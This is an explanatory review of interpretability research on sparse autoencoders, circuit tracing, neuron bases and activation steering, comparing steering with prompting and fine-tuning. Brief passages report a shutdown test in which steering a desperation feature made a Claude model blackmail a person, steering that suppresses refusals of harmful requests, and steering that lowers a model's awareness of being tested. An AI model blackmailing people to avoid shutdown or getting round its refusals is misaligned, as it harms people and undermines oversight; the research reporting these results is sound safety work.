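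Within the range, many features did roughly what their labels suggested. Turning up "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. Turning "Multiple perspectives and balance" up to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%. That feature and another for neutrality tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of the test, and "Multiple perspectives and balance" did so without lowering accuracy on the test.

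Other effects were harder to predict. When the researchers raised "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, gender bias increased by 10% and age bias by 13%, though the feature does not necessarily respond to texts about age. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration raised them by only 3.9. Some of these effects may have occurred because the researchers steered the user's question as well as the model's answer. The scores were also noisy because they were estimated from ten sampled answers to each question.

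The researchers' explanation is that they chose features by the texts that activate them, and a feature's effect on the output may not match those texts. Turning up a feature that activates on discussions of bias might make a model more careful to avoid bias or just more likely to bring it up.

Another team found a similar drawback in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), turning up a feature for refusal made the model harder to trick into answering harmful requests, but the model also refused more safe requests and scored lower on general benchmarks.

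### Negative results, and a reply

The most influential criticism of SAEs came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built SAEs itself. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025, tested whether SAE features help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The crucial test used kinds of prompts that were missing from the detectors' training data. If features correspond to real concepts, a detector built on a few of them should generalize better to new kinds of prompts than one that could rely on any accidental pattern in the activations.

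Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used only the best single SAE feature was clearly worse. Probes with a couple of dozen features fitted the training data well but generalized less well to the new prompts than the ordinary probe did. Training the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

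This experiment was about reading activations, so it does not settle whether features are good for steering. Early comparisons on steering were also discouraging. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford website, cites the finding that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark that covers steering. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows in advance what to look for. OpenAI, for example, used one to find features linked to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general.

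Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied in 2025 with *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, arguing that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to a pattern in the text the model reads, while others mainly affect what it writes, and few do both strongly. A feature chosen by the texts that activate it will therefore often barely change the output.

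To fix this, they gave each feature an output score by briefly amplifying it and measuring how much this favoured the tokens that its direction should promote according to the logit lens. After they discarded features with low scores, steering worked two to three times as well and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. So at least part of the earlier poor results came from how researchers chose features. The filter does not help with detection, though, or with side effects like those in the test on social bias.

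### Two features called "green"

Computing an output score requires intervening on every candidate feature. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tried instead to predict a feature's effect from the other features it influences. When they asked a Claude model for the colour of grass in one word, two features in similar middle layers were active on the same token. Both responded most strongly to text about green in computer code, and both directly promoted tokens for "green". But suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged.

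The two features differed in their connections to later layers. The one that had not affected the answer was connected to features for hex codes, the strings such as 6dbe5b that specify colours on web pages. The other was connected to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model write "green". When Goel and colleagues then asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the first feature did change the answer, from the code for green to the code for blue.

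They ranked the connections by a measure that combines the weight between two features with statistics on how often both are active. A strong weight matters little if the two never occur together. To see whether this information helps in general, they collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, each with a prompt on which suppressing only one of them changed the answer. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. For a group of *n* features, the score is

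(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (*n* − 1)

A score of 0 means that the correct feature always came first. Random ordering gives 0.5 on average.

| What the ranking model saw about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The score in the first row is barely better than chance, which is a serious problem for the usual way of labelling features. Connections clearly helped, but even with all the information, a score of 0.355 in a group of five would put the correct feature, on average, between second and third place. Goel and colleagues say the problem is far from solved. Ten groups is also a small sample, and each was built around one feature that was known to work, whereas someone investigating a new behaviour does not know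 whether any of the candidates affects it. One label per feature also cannot be enough if the same feature matters for hex codes but not for grass.

They also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of several features related to desperation had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it. Turning that feature up made the model blackmail the person, while turning up the others had no effect.

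### Tracing a rhyme

The features in the "green" example came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. While an SAE reconstructs the activations at one point in the model, a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in that layer and later ones. Its features can therefore stand in for those blocks' computation, which makes circuit tracing possible. For a given prompt, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, then draw the strongest links as a graph. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing features in that model and observing its output.

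Anthropic's best-known example, from March 2025, is a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt gave a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" were already active before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in the concept "green", the model wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but didn't rhyme. The whole line changed to lead up to its new ending, which is good evidence that the model had used the planned word while writing the words before it.

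Tracing is slow, however. According to Anthropic's post about this work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The post also warns that some of what the tools show may be an artefact of the tools.

Longer texts are also a problem for ordinary SAEs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that even a short conversation yields thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. They averaged the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. When a model answered a number puzzle wrongly, the ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the averaged features the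 better description of a turn 77% of the time. The averaged features were less useful for picking out one turn among ten (74% correct, against 95% for the ordinary features), because averaging loses specific words.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original aim of breaking models down completely into understandable components. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

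### Back to neurons

Some researchers began to doubt that a second network was necessary. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier that had led much of the field to accept that explanation. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the mixed neurons to flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

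For language models, the argument depends on what one asks about a neuron. Templeton and colleagues had found their features easier to interpret than neurons, but they judged both mainly by the texts that activate them. A feed-forward block adds this sum to the residual stream:

Σ *a*ⱼ *w*ⱼ

Here *a*ⱼ is the activation of neuron *j* and *w*ⱼ is a fixed vector. The formula has the same form as an SAE's decoder, so every neuron already has its own steering vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

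Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). This open model uses only some of its feed-forward neurons for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero on every pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the others. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but the alternative was random text, which is easy to rule out.

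The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So an explanation of one token in a large model may involve far more neurons, even if each one is easy to describe.

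Neurons need no extra training, which is a clear practical advantage. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by what activates them and what they add. In open models, the output vectors of these neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE features had been in DeepMind's test.

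## Does steering work better than prompting or fine-tuning?

A company that wants a more polite model can ask for politeness in the prompt or fine-tune the model on polite examples. Steering is worth the extra work only if it does something better than these methods.

To compare steering fairly with prompting or fine-tuning, researchers should first check whether the behaviour appears. They should also check whether the text stays fluent and answers the user's question, whether the model's other abilities and habits stay the same, and whether the effect holds on inputs unlike those used to find the vector.

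### Strong effects in broken text

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured how often an intervention made a chosen concept appear in the text and how coherent the text remained. It made the test easy by using 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", which leave room for almost any topic.

One method ran the logit lens in reverse. It raised the score of a token such as "Paris", then converted the scores back into an activation with an approximate inverse of the output matrix. For simple concepts, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters, this generally worked better than SAE features, probes or steering vectors. But the interventions often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better.

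Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, combined effect and quality in one score. A language model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it includes the concept (*C*), how closely it relates to the instruction (*I*) and how fluent it is (*F*). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or 0 if any of them is 0:

score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

Suppose we steer a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge and ask it for a recipe ten times. Nine replies repeat the bridge's name in scrambled sentences that barely mention food. Each gets 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 0 for fluency, so its overall score is 0. The tenth is a usable recipe that mentions the bridge in slightly awkward English. It gets 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

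The average over all ten replies is 0.15 out of 2, although every reply got a perfect concept rating. An ordinary average of the three ratings would be 1.07. An unsteered model would score 0, because its recipes would never mention the bridge.

### The AxBench ranking

Wu and colleagues tested two small instruction-tuned models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They steered at two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. Methods that learn from examples were given up to 144 examples per concept. For steering methods, they tried 14 strengths on half of the test instructions and scored the best one on the other half. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

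| Method | How it works | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Learns an edit to activations along a few directions | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | Retrains all the weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one steering vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
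| Difference of means | Subtracts average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | Adds the feature's direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | Adds the probe's weights | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting performed best on average and improved most with the larger model. For every steering method, stronger steering made the replies less relevant to the instruction. Linear probes were among the best detectors of the concepts, almost as good as the difference of means, but their directions were much worse for steering. Li and colleagues had found the same gap between detecting and steering in their work on truthfulness.

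Wu and colleagues classify LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it changes activations, not the model's weights. If it were counted as steering, steering would tie with prompting on the smaller model. The table shows a clearer divide between methods that learn to produce the desired text and methods that compute a direction from stored activations. One learned vector was an exception, scoring only 0.03 on average.

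### Better labels for SAE features

The low score for SAE features may partly reflect bad labels. The AxBench concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website where language models have labelled SAE features. Wu and colleagues say these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. For example, a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" gets that label. They filtered out rare tags and features with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

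Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. They also kept only the best matches, which probably made the task easier than AxBench's. Because developers train these models to respond to prompts, they expect prompting to remain hard to match. They see feature steering as "controlled damage", and therefore as less useful in products than in research.

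### Fifteen measures in SteerScope

AxBench covers only two kinds of side effect, lost relevance and lost fluency. In October 2026, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced SteerScope, which compares 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models. Its 15 measures include one for how clearly the concept appears and three for new languages and dependence on training data.

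The other eleven are side effects:

- relevance and fluency
- general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions
- truthfulness and two forms of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

For each side effect, the researchers divide the loss by the range of its scale. A fall in fluency from 1.8 to 1.4 on a scale of 0 to 2 counts as 0.2, and a fall in knowledge from 70% to 65% counts as 0.05. The composite side effect is the average of all eleven values. Improvements count as negative losses, so they can offset losses elsewhere.

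The strongest steering method was Heyman and Vandeputte's gated method, which steers some tokens more than others, applied at every layer. It raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2 on the 9B model, with a composite side effect of 0.12, and by 1.20 points on the 2B model, with a composite side effect of 0.11. It beat prompting on AxBench's combined score. But when all eleven side effects were included, no steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects.

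The researchers checked whether this result depended on giving the eleven measures equal weight. They drew a million random sets of weights and looked for any method that had both a stronger effect and a smaller composite side effect than prompting. For the 9B model, they found none in 99.9% of draws. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, they found none in 92%.

This result doesn't show that prompting is always best, because the gated method has a stronger effect, and someone who needs that might accept its larger side effects. However, the method learns by imitating prompting, so it needs a prompt that works before it can replace one. It also needs plenty of examples. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept instead of 144, it raised the 9B model's combined score by 0.91, compared with 1.06 for prompting.

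Weak steering sometimes improved performance on unrelated tests. For example, some vectors raised the 2B model's MMLU score. Reversing these vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the improvement depended on the vectors' direction and was not a general effect of small disturbances.

### The same vectors in other languages

SteerScope also tested methods trained in English on matching instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. It kept each method's strength fixed and compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language. The table gives results for the 9B model on 50 concepts. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages.

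| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Gain in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 1.03 / 0.98 |
| Fixed instruction to mention the concept at any cost | 1.45 / 1.46 | 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.98 / 0.85 |
| Gated steering at every layer | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 1.18 / 1.13 |
| LoRA | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.69 / 0.65 |
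| Difference of means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.30 |

The concept appeared at least as clearly in the other languages as in English, but the answers lost more of their relevance to the question. For the difference of means, this loss nearly doubled.

The second row shows that a blunter prompt can also produce a stronger effect. The blunter prompt raised the concept rating slightly more than gated steering did, but reduced relevance more than twice as much. Gated steering balanced the two better here, although its text was less fluent.

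Steering transferred less well in the smaller model. Prompting kept all of its English gain in the combined score there, the gated method kept 92%, and the difference of means kept only 46%. These percentages can mislead when the original gain is small. For example, a linear probe in the 9B model kept 123% of its English gain, but that gain was only 0.21.

### How much the two rankings prove

SteerScope agrees with AxBench about prompting, but it is not an independent check. It uses the same two models, concepts from the same list, and the same AI judge with the same instructions. Any error in these would affect both rankings.

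Wu and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-4o-mini, with five people who each rated 30 steered texts. The judge's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge was about as reliable as one more human rater, but the human raters agreed only moderately. Jørgensen and Hansen also found several texts that were clearly about the right topic, or a closely related one, but scored 0 for the concept.

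The task probably favours prompting, because it is easy to tell a model to mention baseball. A ranking based on such concepts may not hold for traits that are hard to describe or behaviour that a model has learned to avoid.

The models are also small and date from 2024. In AxBench, prompting's lead grew with model size, while the difference of means didn't improve. But in SteerScope, the gated method also improved with size. Results from two sizes in one family don't show how the methods would compare in the much larger models that companies sell.

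### Vectors that work backwards

A steering vector can work well on average and still fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined the effect on each input separately. They tested contrastive activation addition, which uses the difference of means over A/B questions, on 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B chat and Qwen 1.5 14B chat.

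For each question, they took the score of the answer that showed the behaviour and subtracted the score of the other answer. They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. Differences of 1, 2 and 3 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1 give a slope of 1, which means the vector works as intended. Differences of 3, 2 and 1 give a slope of −1, which means the vector has the opposite effect.

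Every dataset had some questions with a negative slope, and in several datasets they made up almost half. Part of the variation came from the answer letters. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was A and others when it was B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, which suggests that the difficulty depends more on the behaviour or its dataset than on the model.

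They also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, but less well on average. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that follows up this work, the vectors transferred best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. This is inconvenient for developers, who most need steering for behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

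### Side effects on safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested what else changes when researchers steer a safety-related behaviour. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, aiming to reduce bias, hallucination and, as a test of how robust safety training is, refusals of harmful requests. They then measured changes across 18 datasets.

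They scored success as the share of the remaining gap to 100% that steering closed. If a model gave unbiased answers 80% of the time and steering raised this to 84%, steering closed a fifth of the gap.

Steering worked best against refusal, where two methods closed more than half of the gap in Llama and Qwen. For bias, no method closed as much as a fifth of the gap. Results for hallucination depended heavily on the model and the kind of hallucination.

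Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, but social behaviour often got worse, by as much as 76%. This category includes flattery, favouring particular brands and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Steering against refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

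Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but side effects often more than doubled. They also tried steering only when a prompt's activations resembled a chosen pattern. This reduced the side effects and kept most of the benefit, except for bias. The bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones, so the program steered too often.

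These experiments show that a test of reasoning alone would miss the largest side effects. They did not include prompting or fine-tuning, so we can't tell from them whether either would have disturbed the models less.

### One strength for every prompt

A company would probably choose one steering strength and keep it, whatever its users wrote. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering methods under this condition. They chose a strength for each method on separate data, then kept it fixed. To pass, a method had to control the behaviour reliably, preserve the model's general abilities, and keep its effect when the prompt changed.

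The full verdicts on refusal cover two methods in four models. All eight combinations failed on control, so none passed all three requirements. Contrastive activation addition preserved general abilities in all four models, while inference-time intervention did so in none. Only contrastive activation addition in Gemma 7B kept enough of its effect when the prompts changed.

To count as control, a method needs a high final score, a sufficient gain over the unsteered model and consistent results across questions. In Llama 2 7B chat, contrastive activation addition raised the average probability of the desired answer from 0.65 to 0.77 but still didn't meet this standard. Ding and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves, so the verdicts are less informative than the measurements.

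Encoding the questions in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, caused the largest drops. On questions about hallucination, steering had raised the probability of the desired answer in the same Llama model from 0.59 to 0.78, and the encoding lowered it to 0.49. But guessing between two answers would give about 0.5, so these small models may have been unable to read the encoded questions. Asking the model to play a role had mixed results, and in some cases it strengthened the steering.

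### What steering can add to a prompt

Developers can adjust the strength of steering gradually. With prompting, a user who asks for a short answer and gets one that is too short can only rephrase the request and try again. However, increasing the strength of an ordinary steering vector does not reliably produce more of the intended behaviour, and may just damage the text.

*DIAL* (2026) addresses this by training a small add-on network to steer at many different levels. The training target combines the model's predictions with and without an instruction. For a level α, the target probability of each token is proportional to

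*P*(without instruction)¹⁻ᵅ × *P*(with instruction)ᵅ

Suppose a model can begin its reply with either "Hello" or "Ahoy". It normally chooses "Ahoy" 20% of the time, and 80% of the time when told to talk like a pirate. The target probability of "Ahoy" is 50% at α = 0.5, 80% at α = 1 (the same as with the prompt), and about 98% at α = 2. Computing the target directly requires two runs of the model for every token. The add-on network learns to produce a similar result in one run by changing the activations at one layer.

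In tests, the concept rating rose steadily with the chosen level, and Gemma 2 9B kept 96% to 99% of its normal speed. Adding this kind of steering to a prompt made models better at following instructions that a program can check, such as replying in a given format. As with the gated method, the training depends on how the model responds to prompts, so the steering is unlikely to help with an instruction that the model doesn't understand.

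Heyman and Vandeputte point out two other weaknesses of prompts. Text from a user or a web page can override the developer's instruction, and wording that works consistently is hard to find for some behaviours. A steering vector is not part of the text, so there is no instruction to override, but Tan and colleagues found that contrary instructions weaken steering too.

Researchers can also use steering to check whether a feature has the effect its label suggests, which they cannot do with a prompt. Safety researchers use steering to make a model less aware that it is being tested, because a prompt that denies there is a test might make it more suspicious.

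## Why can an intervention fail when the model already holds the right information?

Steering a model towards correct answers can fail because the model lacks the information it needs. It can also fail when a probe can extract the right answer from the model's activations but the model still writes the wrong one. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four kinds of intervention could correct such errors in medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care).

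### Hazards that the model missed

The test used 400 short patient cases. A physician wrote half of them, and the other half were messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 cases contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote advice on each case. A program counted a hazard as detected if the advice contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised 40 false alarms on the 256 harmless cases.

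A linear probe on layer 23 of the same model had an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing gives 50%. If two hazards score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless cases score 0.5 and 0.1, the hazard scores higher in three of the four comparisons, and the AUROC is 75%.

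Basu and colleagues subtract 45 from 98 and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the information the model holds and its output. But the 98 is an AUROC, while the 45 is the share of hazards detected. A fairer comparison is the share of all 400 cases sorted correctly, which was 96% for the probe and 70% for the model, still a large gap.

### Four attempts at correction

The first intervention used another model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through a layer of named concepts. Basu and colleagues overwrote the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Oddly, the setting they report as best turned these concepts off.

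The other three interventions used Qwen. The first used an SAE trained on layer 14 and clamped the 20 features that most distinguished hazards from harmless cases. The second, which the paper calls activation patching, steered at layer 22 with the difference of means between detected and missed hazards. The third did the same at layer 23.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Random control (corrected, lost) |
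|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

In Steerling-8B, changing random concepts did no worse than changing the relevant ones. Weak steering in Qwen produced no net gain. At strength 5, steering with the layer 23 vector gave a net gain of 10 detected hazards, while a random vector gave a net loss of 6, so the direction mattered once the steering was strong enough. The best result, at strength 10, raised detected hazards from 65 to 80, or 56% of the total. Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods correct a minority of errors at best,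 and they suspect a fundamental limit.

### Which conclusions survive

The scoring accounted for about half of the 79 hazards Qwen appeared to miss. Qwen often advised contacting the patient's healthcare provider, which was not on the list of phrases. With a better list, it detected 105 of the 144 hazards (73%). Another 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, where "call your doctor" may not be the right advice.

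Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring does not bias their estimates of the interventions' effects, because they scored steered and unsteered answers the same way. But they also used the scores to sort hazards into "detected" and "missed" before computing the vectors. If half of the "missed" group differed only in wording, the vectors partly reflect that difference, and some of the corrections may only rephrase the answer.

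The paper tests the vectors on the same 144 hazards used to compute them, which tends to exaggerate the effect. It also doesn't report how steering affected the 256 harmless cases, so a vector that made the model raise the alarm about everything would still score very well.

The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The SAE was trained on only 62,662 activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. About 1,455 of those features were active on an average token, which is far from sparse. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active out of a million or more. It is also suspicious that the intervention had no effect at all, because replacing the activations at layer 14 with the SAE's imperfect copy would normally change at least a few answers. The edit may not have been applied correctly.

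The probe's score also calls for caution, because writing style may have raised it. Its AUROC was already 96% at the first layer, so much of the difference between hazardous and harmless cases must lie in their words. The physician had written 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A detector that recognised only who had written a case would reach an AUROC of 83%, so writing style can't explain the whole result.

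The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The activations separated these cases better than the model's advice did, and even with the better list of phrases the model missed 39 hazards. A single vector at one layer fixed only a minority of the errors as scored, and only at high strength. The study can't show that interpretability methods in general fail at correction, since it covers one task, two models with about 8 billion parameters, and a poor SAE. Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. That seems sensible because it doesn't depend on an intervention working, though someone should first test the probe on messages from a new source.

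### Directions that detect and directions that steer

A better experiment might still have found a gap between detecting hazards and correcting missed ones. In Qwen, the direction from missed to detected hazards had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the direction from harmless cases to hazards. The two directions are 60° apart, so a step along one moves only half as far along the other.

A probe's direction can also be bad for steering because the probe gives little weight to noisy numbers. Suppose the average activations of hazards and harmless cases differ by (2, 1). Within each group, the first number has a standard deviation of 4 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Under standard assumptions, the best linear detector divides each difference by the variance, which gives (2/16, 1/1) = (0.125, 1). Adding this direction to an activation changes the second number eight times as much as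 the first, although the group averages differ twice as much in the first.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how the activations vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best detector, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

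For truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best steering direction was always closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. This also held in 59 of 60 comparisons at other layers. Steering with the probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means for truthfulness, but worked about as well for sentiment.

This supports the general point but doesn't explain the triage result, because Basu and colleagues had already steered with differences of means. Another of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments comes closer to explaining it. They looked at factual questions that a model got wrong but answered correctly in at least one of five further attempts. Steering the models towards "unknown" corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for steering in a random direction. The vector was meant to make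 the models say they didn't know, so one with a better target might retrieve more facts. The original vector increased abstentions by 18 to 44 points on wrong answers that changed between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that the model kept repeating.

### When later layers do not respond

A vector has no effect if the rest of the model does not respond to it. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) calculated how the output of four models would respond to a small step in any direction. Nearly all the sensitivity was in about 1% of the available dimensions, and those dimensions varied with the text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the model from the triage study, the median was about 23 directions out of 3,584.

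They express the effect of a small step on the probability *P* of words related to a concept as a product:

change in *P* ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the step changes the output scores. Responsiveness equals √(*P*(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the probability of the concept's words, so it is close to zero when those words are very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is the correlation between how much each word's score changes and whether the word belongs to the concept. If any factor is close to zero, so is the effect, and a negative alignment suppresses the concept.

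The softmax function explains the second factor. Adding 1 to a token's score raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only 0.27%. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. A model about to reassure a patient may give any urgent advice so little probability that a moderate intervention can't make the model give it.

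Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only the directions that the later layers respond to. Steering with these probes worked 17% to 118% better than with ordinary probes, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. So at least part of the gap between detecting and steering is avoidable.

Their results also suggest why one fixed vector is a crude correction. The direction that best promoted a concept varied considerably from one text to another. The physician's cases covered 18 types of hazard, from anaphylaxis to drug interactions, and the model may have missed them for different reasons. A vector averaged over all the cases may suit few of them.

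### Self-repair

Basu and colleagues attributed the failure of their SAE to later layers that compensate for a change. They did not measure this compensation, but other researchers have observed it and call it self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for individual attention heads in several models, but describes the process as imperfect and noisy. Imperfect repair could weaken an intervention, but it is unlikely to cancel one exactly in all 144 cases.

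*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation of self-repair than a backup system that switches on after damage. Suppose one neuron raises the score of "true" by 4 points, and a later neuron always subtracts a quarter of whatever the first one adds. Together they add 3 points, so deleting the first neuron lowers the score by 3 points instead of 4. The second neuron seems to have repaired a quarter of the damage, although it followed the same rule as before.

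Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four models, including Qwen 2.5 7B. They weakened the one or two neurons that mattered most for the verdict in steps, and measured the contribution *E* of each later component:

*E* = *a* + γλ

λ is 1 when the original signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed, while *a* is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. The measurements lay close to straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on would show a sudden rise. Of 81 later components, 68 followed the rule, and 52 of those were counterweights.

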